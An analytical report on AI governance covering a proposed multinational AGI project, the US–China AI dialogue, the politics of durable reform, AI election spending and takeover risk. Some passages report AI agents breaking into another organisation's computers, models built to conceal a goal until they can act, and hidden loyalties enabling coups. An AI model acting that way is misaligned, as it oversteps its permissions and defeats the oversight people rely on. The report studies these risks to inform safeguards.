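Forethought also proposes safeguards besides voting. The project would put half its data centres in the United States and the rest in other founding countries, with kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use. It would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that six would have to agree to decrypt them. New Zealand might then be able to stop a training run that it lacked the votes to prevent.

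Technical vetoes of this kind depend on physical security. A government could send soldiers into a data centre on its own territory and disconnect the switch. The weights also have to be on the chips in usable form while a model is running, so the host country might be able to copy them. The draft would still make a seizure slower and more obvious, and other members could respond by withholding chips or trade.

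| Arrangement | Who owns the main assets | How members vote | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | An international authority | Majority, with no veto over punishments | Inspection and punishment |
| Intelsat, from 1973 | Members jointly | By use, with a 40% cap | Mostly shared benefits |
| CERN | CERN | One vote per member | None over outside laboratories |
| IAEA | Member countries and their companies | A board of 35 countries | Inspection and reports to the UN |
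| Forethought's project | Members and investors | By equity, with 52% for the US | Trade limits, kill switches and divided weights |

*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* argues that corporations should develop AGI and that people around the world should be encouraged to buy their shares. It pairs this with better corporate governance and a government-defined framework for responsible development. This would be simpler and quicker to set up than a joint project. It would spread the profits but, at least on current terms, would spread control much less. Foreigners can buy Anthropic's shares, but its founders still have most of the votes, and in June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from two of the company's models, whether or not they owned shares.

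### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and warn each other of serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they announced the arrangement after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe a dialogue on risks and benefits, a channel for incidents and another exchange in November.

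In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. He expected Trump and Xi to take the dialogue further when they met in Shenzhen the following week.

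A warning channel needs rules about when to use it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. One likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

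Such warnings could prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would be valuable even if the two governments agreed on nothing else. But neither country gains a right to inspect the other's laboratories or delay its training runs. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so both countries still expect to gain from competing.

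### What each side would gain

To join a shared project, the United States would have to believe that it was better than a national one. Forethought suggests that allies could pay part of the cost, provide researchers and guarantee supplies of chips and chipmaking machines. A larger lead over other developers might also let the project pause for a few months at a dangerous point. American companies already raise enormous sums on their own, so money is probably the weakest attraction, while a secure supply of chips is more valuable.

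Smaller countries have more to bargain with than they did in 1964, when the Europeans considered a rival satellite system and realised they could not build one. Today the Netherlands could withhold ASML's lithography machines, and Japan could withhold chemicals and equipment that chipmakers need. Forethought also suggests that allies could close their markets to American AI or threaten to supply China. Taiwan is the most important supplier, because TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips, but it would get the least from Forethought's plan. It would not be a founding member, because that might discourage China from joining.

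Threats to withhold supplies are risky for a small country. ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington could retaliate. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, European carmakers ran short of basic chips, and the Dutch suspended their order within two months. Countries acting together would be harder to punish, which is why the Europeans negotiated over Intelsat as a bloc.

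Countries without such companies can offer land, electricity and money, which can get them access to computing but not much control over it. In November 2025 the US government authorised sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met American security and reporting requirements. Countries with large markets can gain more control. For example, a developer that wants European customers must follow the EU's rules wherever it trains its models.

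The suppliers' bargaining power may not last. Chips keep working for years after delivery, so a Dutch or Taiwanese threat to cut off supplies would be much weaker once American companies had enough chips or could make them at home. Forethought's draft would postpone its permanent arrangements for up to five years after AGI exists, or until 2045 if that came first. The Europeans could wait for a better deal on satellites because they expected the American lead to shrink. If AGI made the American lead grow instead, America's allies would be renegotiating after losing most of their bargaining power.

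## Why do some transfers of power last while others are reversed?

A transfer of power is more likely to last if it creates groups with money, organisation and a reason to defend it. It is easier to reverse if a few powerful groups lose a lot and everyone else gains a little. Suppose a rule saves 100 million households $10 a year each and costs five companies $200 million a year each. The gains and losses both come to $1 billion, but each company has 20 million times as much at stake as each household. The companies will pay for lobbyists and election advertising, while few households will write a letter.

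### Policy feedback

A policy can strengthen or weaken the groups that will later defend or attack it, an effect political scientists call policy feedback. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) reviews the early research. A policy can create "spoils" that give people a reason to organise, as pensions did for veterans of the American Civil War, who then demanded larger ones. It can also strengthen an existing organisation, as in Sweden, where unions ran the unemployment funds, which gave workers a reason to join a union.

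People also make plans around a policy, which can make it expensive to abandon. American Social Security pays today's pensioners from today's workers' contributions. If Congress had replaced it with private savings, workers would have had to pay for their parents' retirement as well as their own. Pierson thinks this partly explains why President Reagan could not restructure public pensions. Britain's earnings-related scheme was less mature, so Margaret Thatcher's government could move much of the country's pension provision to the private sector.

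A policy can also lead its opponents to organise. American regulations of the early 1970s covered many industries at once, and companies that had little else in common formed or revived joint lobbies such as the Business Roundtable. A law covering every business that uses AI might have the same effect, while a law covering only frontier developers would give most businesses no reason to oppose it.

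*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik 2008) examines why some American reforms survived after Congress passed them. Airline deregulation lasted because it destroyed much of the old system. Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares and routes, several established airlines went bankrupt, and new ones built their businesses around the freedom to compete. Reforms of government purchasing in the 1990s were less secure. According to *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman 2008), they won over career officials and brought in new technology suppliers, but the old interest groups remained.

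The timing of costs and benefits also matters. A 1988 law expanded Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, but charged them for the new benefits before most of those benefits began. Congress repealed the law 16 months after passing it, as the IBM Center for The Business of Government recounts.

Pierson acknowledged that most of the evidence for the theory consists of examples, which do not show how often feedback occurs. It is easy to credit a reform's survival to whoever supported it. Brown University's *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, a summary of a later essay by Patashnik, adds that the theory developed when American politics was less polarised. Beneficiaries may be less able to protect a policy today if their own party wants to repeal it.

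### Germany's payments for renewable energy

Renewable energy is a good test because governments have both rewarded clean producers and penalised polluters. *Winning coalitions for climate policy* (Meckling, Kelsey and colleagues, 2015) recommends starting with the rewards, because subsidies and clean-energy standards create companies, investors and workers who will later support a price on carbon emissions. Many economists would start with the carbon price, because it lets each polluter find the cheapest way to cut emissions.

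Germany began by rewarding renewable producers. From 1991, a law required utilities to buy electricity from them, at 90% of the average retail price for wind and solar power. The law's early supporters included owners of small hydroelectric plants in conservative Bavaria. The utilities did not fight it very hard because they expected it to cost them little.

By 1997 wind power had grown, and the government proposed to cut the payments. *The Politics and Policy of Energy System Transformation* (Jacobsson and Lauber, 2006) describes a demonstration against the cut by metalworkers, farmers, church groups and environmentalists. The machine builders' association also defended the payments, and the proposal lost by eight votes to seven in a parliamentary committee. Few of the wind companies and their suppliers were of any size when the law passed, so this is fairly direct evidence of a policy creating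 its own defenders.

A German law passed in 2000 guaranteed fixed prices for renewable electricity for twenty years. By 2012 households, farmers and cooperatives owned nearly half of the country's renewable capacity, while energy companies owned about an eighth. Under the four-part test this was a real transfer of power, because the new owners had their own plants and a legal right to sell the electricity.

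The last step in the argument, that subsidies led to carbon pricing, is harder to establish. The renewable energy industry had called for a national carbon price before Germany introduced one for heating and transport fuels in 2021, at €25 a tonne. But mass climate protests in 2019 and EU emissions targets also put pressure on the government. The EU's carbon market had already opened in 2005, when renewables supplied only about a tenth of German electricity.

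The German coalition did not protect all its members equally. Electricity customers paid for the guaranteed prices through a surcharge, which reached almost 7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2017. Owners of existing plants kept their twenty-year guarantees, but the government sharply cut the guaranteed prices for new solar plants in 2012, just as cheap Chinese panels were arriving, and employment in the solar industry more than halved within a few years.

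### Carbon prices and subsidies that fell or survived

Australia introduced a carbon price in July 2012 and repealed it two years later. About 350 large emitters initially paid A$23 a tonne. *Impact of the Carbon Price on Australia's Electricity Demand, Supply and Emissions* (O'Gorman and Jotzo, 2014) estimated that the carbon price reduced emissions from electricity by 11 to 17 million tonnes over the two years. But Prime Minister Julia Gillard had promised before the 2010 election not to introduce a carbon tax, and Tony Abbott won the next election on a promise to abolish it.

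Gillard's government had used much of the revenue from the carbon price for tax cuts and higher pensions. Abbott kept these when he abolished the carbon price, so households could keep the benefit without defending the policy that had paid for it. The Senate blocked his attempt to abolish a A$10 billion public clean energy bank that Gillard's government had set up. His government reduced Australia's renewable energy target but did not remove it. The parts of the programme that financed particular companies therefore survived better than the price on polluters.

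E&E News reports that Kelsey pointed to failed carbon-trading plans in Australia and the United States, and that Meckling thought weak local environmental policies might have contributed to the failures. Weak local policies do not fully explain the Australian case, because Australia had required electricity retailers to buy renewable power since 2001 and so already had a renewable industry when the carbon price began. It also had a large coal industry and a prime minister who had broken a promise.

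Other carbon prices have lasted much longer. Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991, long before it had much of a wind or solar industry. *Carbon Taxes and CO₂ Emissions* (Andersson, 2019) compared Sweden with a weighted average of similar countries. After Sweden introduced the carbon tax and extended value-added tax to fuel, its annual transport emissions were on average almost 11% lower than the comparison predicted. The paper attributed about 6 percentage points of this to the carbon tax alone. *The European Union Emissions Trading System Reduced CO₂ Emissions Despite Low Prices* (Bayer and Aklin, 2020) estimated that the EU carbon market prevented more than a billion tonnes of emissions between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of the EU's total.

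British Columbia introduced a carbon tax in 2008 and initially returned all the revenue through cuts in other taxes. After more than 16 years, the province abolished the tax for consumers in April 2025, after Canada's federal government had dropped its own consumer charge. Large industrial emitters still pay a carbon price.

Governments also cut subsidies, even when the recipients are organised. Spain's generous subsidies set off a solar boom in 2008, and the government later cut them even for plants that investors had already built. Dozens of investors took Spain to international arbitration, but the government did not restore the subsidies.

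The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 is an even harder case for the theory. It gave tax credits to clean energy, and most of the resulting investment went to districts with Republican representatives. In 2024, eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all the credits. In July 2025, nearly all of those still in the House voted for a law that ended the credits for wind and solar projects years early. The law cut credits for nuclear power and batteries less. The wind and solar beneficiaries had money and organisation, but they had less than three years to build factories before the vote, and party loyalty outweighed their influence.

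These cases suggest that defenders help but are neither necessary nor sufficient. Germany's early history supports Meckling and colleagues' argument quite well, but Sweden shows that a government can begin with the penalty.

### The Atomic Energy Acts

The United States began the nuclear age with a state monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred private companies from owning reactors and gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that could produce it.

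The commission still needed companies to do the work. General Electric ran its plutonium plant at Hanford, Union Carbide ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and Westinghouse developed a reactor for submarines. In 1951 the commission also began letting teams of chemical and electricity companies study secret reactor data. These companies learned the technology at public expense and could then ask for the right to own it.

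The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms own reactors under licence. Some Democratic senators wanted the Atomic Energy Commission to generate and sell electricity itself, much as the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) did. They held up the bill for almost two weeks but won only limited concessions. President Eisenhower disliked the TVA and had called it an example of "creeping socialism", but towns and cooperatives depended on its power. No town yet bought electricity from the commission, so public nuclear power had few customers to defend it.

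Congress left some control with the government in 1954. The government owned the nuclear fuel until 1964 and still controls nuclear weapons. Private firms also needed public help, because insurers would not cover the full cost of an accident. In 1957 Congress limited the companies' liability and promised up to $500 million of government money for each accident.

A public AI programme that hired OpenAI or Google to run its laboratory could have the same problem as the commission. The contractors would gain expertise and a reason to end the public monopoly, unless hospitals, universities or other users had come to rely on it.

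### Electricity holding companies

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 lasted seventy years, much longer than the nuclear monopoly. Electricity groups had built layers of holding companies, which own shares in other companies, so that investors could control many local utilities with a small investment at the top. The act required the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, to limit each group to a single connected system in most cases. It also generally banned more than two layers of holding companies above a utility.

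The industry fought the law before and after it passed. A Senate investigation found that utility lobbyists had sent Congress thousands of telegrams in the names of people who had not written them. Many companies then refused to register with the SEC until the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1938. By the late 1950s the number of registered holding companies had fallen from more than 200 to fewer than 20.

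The break-up left few strong defenders of the law. The newly independent utilities had little reason to want a permanent ban on mergers, because their shareholders could make money by selling to a larger group. Consumer groups and publicly owned utilities did oppose repeal, though the law's benefit to any one household was small and hard to see. Even the SEC recommended repeal in the early 1980s, because it thought the law had achieved its purpose.

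Congress repealed the act in 2005, with effect from February 2006. Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway had supported repeal, and in March 2006 it completed its purchase of PacifiCorp, a utility serving six western states. Other large mergers followed. But the old pyramids of holding companies did not come back, so part of the reorganisation lasted after the law was repealed.

If a court split up a company such as Google, the new companies might later want to merge again, as the Baby Bells did.

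### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI policy already has organised groups on both sides. The two largest spent heavily on the November 2026 elections to Congress, mostly through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited money if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter regulation and has received money from Anthropic.

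| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
| Largest direct contest, the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for the House in June, although Public First spent nearly twice as much as its opponent on the race. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who also wrote state AI laws, won seats with Public First's help.

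Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its success rate of 85% cannot be compared directly with Public First's 59%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates safe from competitive races for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 others. Its success rate was therefore 91% overall but 56% in competitive races, and neither figure shows that its money changed any result.

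The AI groups also spent far more on primaries than on general elections. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites The Intercept's count that they put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that in one of those general elections, Building the Future, a group linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

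Campaign spending did not reliably win agreement either. According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he later supported state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed. The group's victory over Bores also mobilised people who favoured regulation. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation, and another major donor, Ron Conway, said he would give no more.

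Democrats won both houses of Congress, and AI was probably one of many reasons. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Polls before the election suggested that voters ranked AI well below other issues, so the exit poll may overstate AI's influence.

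Data centres gave the opposition local support that chatbots had not, because residents could blame a particular building for noise or higher electricity bills and could vote on it. Forty-three cities backed restrictions on data centres. These residents clearly have a stake in where companies build, but they may not have a stake in who decides what the models do.

The side favoring regulation has a more serious weakness. Much of its money comes from Anthropic, which is among the companies that stricter laws would regulate, and from people connected with it. If Congress considered a law that Anthropic disliked, such as one ending its founders' control, Public First might lose its largest source of funds or stay out of the debate.

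### The fight over state AI laws

Federal pre-emption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The AI industry wants one national standard because different rules in fifty states could be expensive to follow. Many state officials want to keep their laws, at least until Congress passes equally strong ones.

The industry's supporters have tried several ways to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Republicans were trying again by November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband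 Breakfast, 2026) notes that none of the measures the administration took over the following year was a statute.

Pressure worked in some states even without a statute. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but delayed its start. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. Because the original law never took effect, nobody had gained protections from it that they might have fought to keep. In Utah, a Republican AI safety bill died after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill, then unseated a state senator with 69.5% of the primary vote.

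State officials have strongly defended their own authority. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a new House proposal in June. Within two weeks, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, had signed a letter against it. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association also asked Congress on 22 November to preserve the states' role. These officials have staff, voters and access to Congress. Their interest in keeping their authority also crosses party lines, and the American clean-energy credits show that support from both parties can be hard to achieve.

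The main House bill has moved toward letting states keep stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The July version would have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan proposed a federal floor instead, which would override only weaker state laws. If the federal law gave developers 30 days to report an accident and one state gave them 15, the July version might override the state's deadline, while a floor would let the state keep it.

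By early December Trahan had not released the full text, and Obernolte had not accepted her changes. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, still wanted one standard for the whole country. Fiefia objected to even a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His group's opponents lose little by waiting, since it is easier to block a bill than to pass one. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January but usually need 60 votes, and Trump can veto whatever they pass.

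### Which AI reforms would find defenders?

Proposals for changing who controls AI would create very different groups of supporters.

| Reform | Who might defend it later | Why it might still fall |
|---|---|---|
| Public computing | Universities and start-ups that use it | Congress can cut the budget each year |
| Equal access to models and clouds | Makers of AI applications | Large suppliers can offer them private deals |
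| Separation of clouds from models | Managers of the new companies | Shareholders can profit from a merger |
| Public shares that pay a dividend | Everyone who receives it | People may defend the payment but not the votes |
| A licensing agency | Its staff and independent testers | It may depend on the developers' expertise |
| Worker seats on boards | Unions and the worker directors | Few AI employees belong to a union |
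| A temporary pause | Safety groups and some voters | Every developer loses money at once |

A dividend would probably create the largest group of people with a reason to defend the transfer. In 1999 Alaskans voted 83% to 17% against spending part of their oil fund's earnings on public services. But Alaska's politicians have since paid smaller dividends than the old formula would have given. Australia's experience suggests that a later Congress could also weaken the Sanders bill by abolishing the commission that votes the shares while still sending the payments.

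Public computing would create a smaller but better organised group of supporters. A university that had built its research around a public data centre would lobby to keep it, much as towns defended the TVA. To last, the programme would need to open quickly and serve users in many states, preferably ones that elect different parties. California's CalCompute still has no computers, so it has no users to defend it.

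A pause on AI development would be the hardest to keep in place. Developers, chipmakers and investors would know what it was costing them every day, but nobody could point to a disaster it had prevented. Many voters distrust AI, so a pause might pass after a serious accident. To keep it in force, its supporters would need an organisation that stayed active after the accident left the news.

Reformers could try to copy Germany by first funding public laboratories and independent testing, then asking the people who worked there to support stricter controls. But wind companies benefit from penalties on coal because they sell more electricity when coal becomes expensive. Start-ups, testing firms and university laboratories mostly benefit when AI grows, so they might fight hard for access to the best models and still oppose any law that slowed the development of new ones.

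## Does spreading power make AI development safer?

A transfer of power can last and still make AI development more dangerous. If it adds developers, they may cut corners to beat one another, and there are more of them who could make a terrible mistake. But if only one developer is left, its leaders or the government that controls it might use AI to take power over everyone else. Having few frontier developers and giving many independent people the right to stop them might address both dangers. Nobody has tried this with AI, and it would have serious drawbacks.

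### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of developers who trade safety for speed. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

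| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI is safe | 1 |
| Another team wins and that team's AI is safe | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

The letter e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, all of them choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it might have won anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when:

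s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e × n)

If the answer is above 1, the teams choose total safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(e × n). With e = 1 and µ = 1, it is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Putting other numbers into the formulas shows how much depends on the assumptions:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
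| 1 | 1 | Nothing about capabilities | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | Its own capability | 67% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1 | Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| 1 | 2 | Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 5 | Its own capability | 3% | 1.3% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and so does a higher µ, because a team then gains less by cutting corners. Knowing how capable teams are makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak will take large risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions. The last row is an exception to the rule that more teams mean more risk. Only weak teams take large risks there, and the winner of a race among five teams is less likely to be weak than the winner of a race between two.

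These percentages are not forecasts. The result depends on the assumptions that only one team can win, that precautions always slow a team down, and that any team can be completely safe if it goes slowly enough. A lone team in this model has no reason to take any risk, but a real one might be careless or wrong about its technology. Commenters in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion, suggested that teams would need some safety to make a useful product, and that the model should include a regulator.

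A regulator that could enforce a safety level of at least 0.9 would change the result a great deal. With e = 1 and µ = 1, every team would choose exactly 0.9, and the risk would be 10% whether there were two teams or five. The model also leaves out abuse of power. A lone developer that built a safe AI and used it to rule everyone else would count as a success.

### The unilateralist's curse

Having more developers can be dangerous even if they are not rivals. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want the common good, any of whom can take an action that affects everyone. If they each rely on their own judgement, somebody will act more often than is best for the group, because the person who most underestimates the harm is the most likely to go ahead.

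Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each of n independent developers has a probability p of wrongly releasing it. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 5%, the chance of at least one release is 5% with one developer, about 23% with five and about 40% with ten. One release may be enough to cause harm, since nobody can withdraw published weights. But the formula overstates the danger if developers tend to make the same mistakes. Ten developers who all relied on the same test would be no more likely than one to release the model. Real developers are somewhere between these extremes, because they read each other's research but test their own models.

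Bostrom and his colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. They concede that history does not clearly support the principle, as *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, points out. People who act alone are sometimes right. After the Standard Oil break-up, the directors of Standard Oil of Indiana were right to adopt the refining process that headquarters had rejected.

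*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse does not affect every group, because people who know about it can allow for it. For ten developers to keep their joint risk of a wrong release at 5%, each would have to reduce its own risk from 5% to about 0.5%, which would be hard for a company that expects a competitor to release first.

### How a small group could seize power

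The main safety argument for dispersing power is that AI could free rulers from needing other people's help. Until now, even dictators have depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. A leader whose AI systems could do all that work would not have to persuade anyone to do it.

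Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons research could let a small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. They are most concerned about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, who could make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of to the law, build in a hidden loyalty that testers fail to notice, or keep the most capable systems for their own use. Such AI would be far more capable than the systems that existed when they wrote in April 2025.

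Having several developers of similar strength would make it harder for anyone to seize power. They could check each other's systems for hidden loyalties, and a government could buy from more than one of them. Competition would also give each developer a reason to sell its best models instead of keeping them for itself. A single developer might know so much more than its auditors that nobody could contradict it, and any flaw in its systems would affect every part of the government that used them.

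Davidson and his co-authors would share some AI capabilities more widely than others, though. They think AI for strategic planning should usually be widely available, but cyber capabilities should go first to people who protect critical systems. They would have several government bodies oversee military capabilities rather than share them widely.

Hidden loyalties are possible in principle, since researchers have already built models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. But nobody knows how many leaders would want to seize power, and the report makes no estimate. Having several companies would also do little to protect against a president who controlled all of them.

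Preventing a seizure of power may also reduce the risk that AI itself escapes human control. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to stage a coup would have to trust AI systems to carry it out, and could not easily use other people to keep those systems in check. If so, spreading power does not always conflict with preventing accidents.

### Losing power without a coup

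Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coups report, also thinks power could become extremely concentrated without any dramatic event. In the scenario she described to interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi, Americans still vote, but political parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies. The candidates compete to offer bigger state payments. Citizens grow richer and mostly accept this, while a few people decide the country's foreign policy and which AI systems to build.

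In Hadshar's scenario, citizens lose influence because nobody needs their work. A strike would achieve nothing, and a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to please anyone else. Public dividends alone would not prevent this, since the citizens in the scenario already receive generous payments. They might not notice their loss of influence if the same companies' systems selected most of what they read.

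Qureshi objected that people would defend votes they had fought hard to win, and that earlier totalitarian regimes had fallen. Hadshar replied that people could keep their votes even as those votes came to matter less. Rival powers had conquered Nazi Germany and outcompeted the Soviet Union, but a single global power would have no such rivals.

Hadshar's strongest counterargument is that almost everyone would lose, including most people who are powerful today, so they all have a reason to resist. Continued competition could also help, because the short lag between closed and open models makes it hard for any company to keep an ability to itself for long. That could change if one company automated its research first and pulled far ahead. Each step in Hadshar's account is plausible, but no one has measured how likely they are to all happen.

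### One Western project or several?

Both dangers arise in the debate over whether the United States and its allies should merge their leading developers into a single project to build artificial general intelligence. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) guesses that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but calls the question very uncertain.

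| Issue | How a merger might help | How it might fail or do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western companies | They would stop competing | Teams inside the project might still race, and companies would stop competing to look safer |
| Racing with China | Pooled chips could lengthen the American lead and leave time to pause | China might merge its own developers |
| Theft of model weights | There would be fewer systems to guard, with more government help | A more valuable target would attract more serious attacks |
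| Concentration of power | The project's rules could include checks and balances | No Western competitor could expose abuses, and the project would be closer to the president |

Pooling American chips in one project could lengthen or shorten the country's lead over China. If the United States were six months ahead and pooling added another six, the project could pause for up to a year without falling behind. But if China responded by merging its own developers and gained eight months, the American lead would shrink to four months. Any pause might also be politically difficult if Congress had funded the project to beat China.

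Supporters of a merger can reply that every additional project is another chance for someone to build a dangerous system. Forethought thinks regulation could restrain several companies almost as well as a merger could, but doubts that any rules would restrain a single project once it was very powerful. This comparison is a little uneven, because a regulator might also struggle to control a few companies worth trillions of dollars. However, several companies would at least have commercial reasons to report each other's violations.

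Forethought suggests a compromise in which one project trains the models and many companies adapt them and sell access. This would spread the use of AI more widely than if the project kept its models to itself. But one organisation would still decide what to train, and the government could later withdraw the companies' access.

### Few developers and many vetoes

Racing gets worse as the number of developers grows, but power is easier to seize when fewer people have to consent. A country could therefore allow only a small number of frontier developers and require each to get approval from several independent bodies before its largest training runs and riskiest releases. These bodies might be a regulator, a legislative committee, a court and representatives of the developer's staff. The approval requirement would act like the safety floor in the racing model, and anyone planning to misuse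 an AI model would have to deceive or win over every body.

Davidson and colleagues recommend parts of this arrangement, including strong independent boards and government approval for some dangerous projects. They especially like contracts that give both the company and the government a veto, because these would be relatively easy to set up. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes checks and balances among the public, the state, companies and AI systems, based on the separation of powers and federalism. The paper's argument is conceptual, without evidence of how well such checks would work.

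Simple arithmetic shows the appeal and the drawback of adding vetoes. Suppose each veto-holder would recognise half of all dangerous projects, mistakenly object to a fifth of the safe ones, and decide independently of the others.

| Rule | Dangerous projects stopped | Safe projects blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One veto-holder | 50% | 20% |
| Any of three can veto | 87.5% | 49% |
| Two of three must object | 50% | 10% |

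Without vetoes, if three developers each had a 5% chance of wrongly releasing a model, the chance that at least one did so would be about 14%. With ten developers, it would be 40%. If any of three veto-holders could stop a release, these risks would fall to about 2% and 6%. On these numbers, ten developers subject to three vetoes would be safer than three developers without vetoes.

The obvious drawback is **deadlock**, since nearly half of all safe projects would fail to win approval, including some that might have produced new medicines or better defences against other AI systems. Poland's old parliament had a similar problem. From 1652 a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed, and under King Augustus III, in the mid-eighteenth century, only one session passed any laws. Requiring two objections out of three to block a project would prevent most deadlocks but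 also let through half of the dangerous projects.

**Capture** would make the vetoes less independent than they appear. Foreign governments bribed Polish deputies to use their veto, and an AI company could similarly pay one body to block a competitor. It could also influence several bodies at once by supplying their information. 80,000 Hours imagines an oversight council in 2032 on which a company called Apex holds only three of nine seats but gets the decisions it wants because it also provides the AI systems that advise the other members. If three veto-holders all relied on the same company's test, a dangerous project that passed the test would get past all three.

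A safeguard can also strengthen the people who run it. Hadshar told Qureshi that audits for hidden loyalties would make it harder for a company to stage a coup, but would prevent a well-intentioned company from adding a way to disable its systems if a government abused them. Government oversight of laboratories restrains company leaders but gives officials more power. Giving several people a veto would therefore add very little protection if they all answered to the president.

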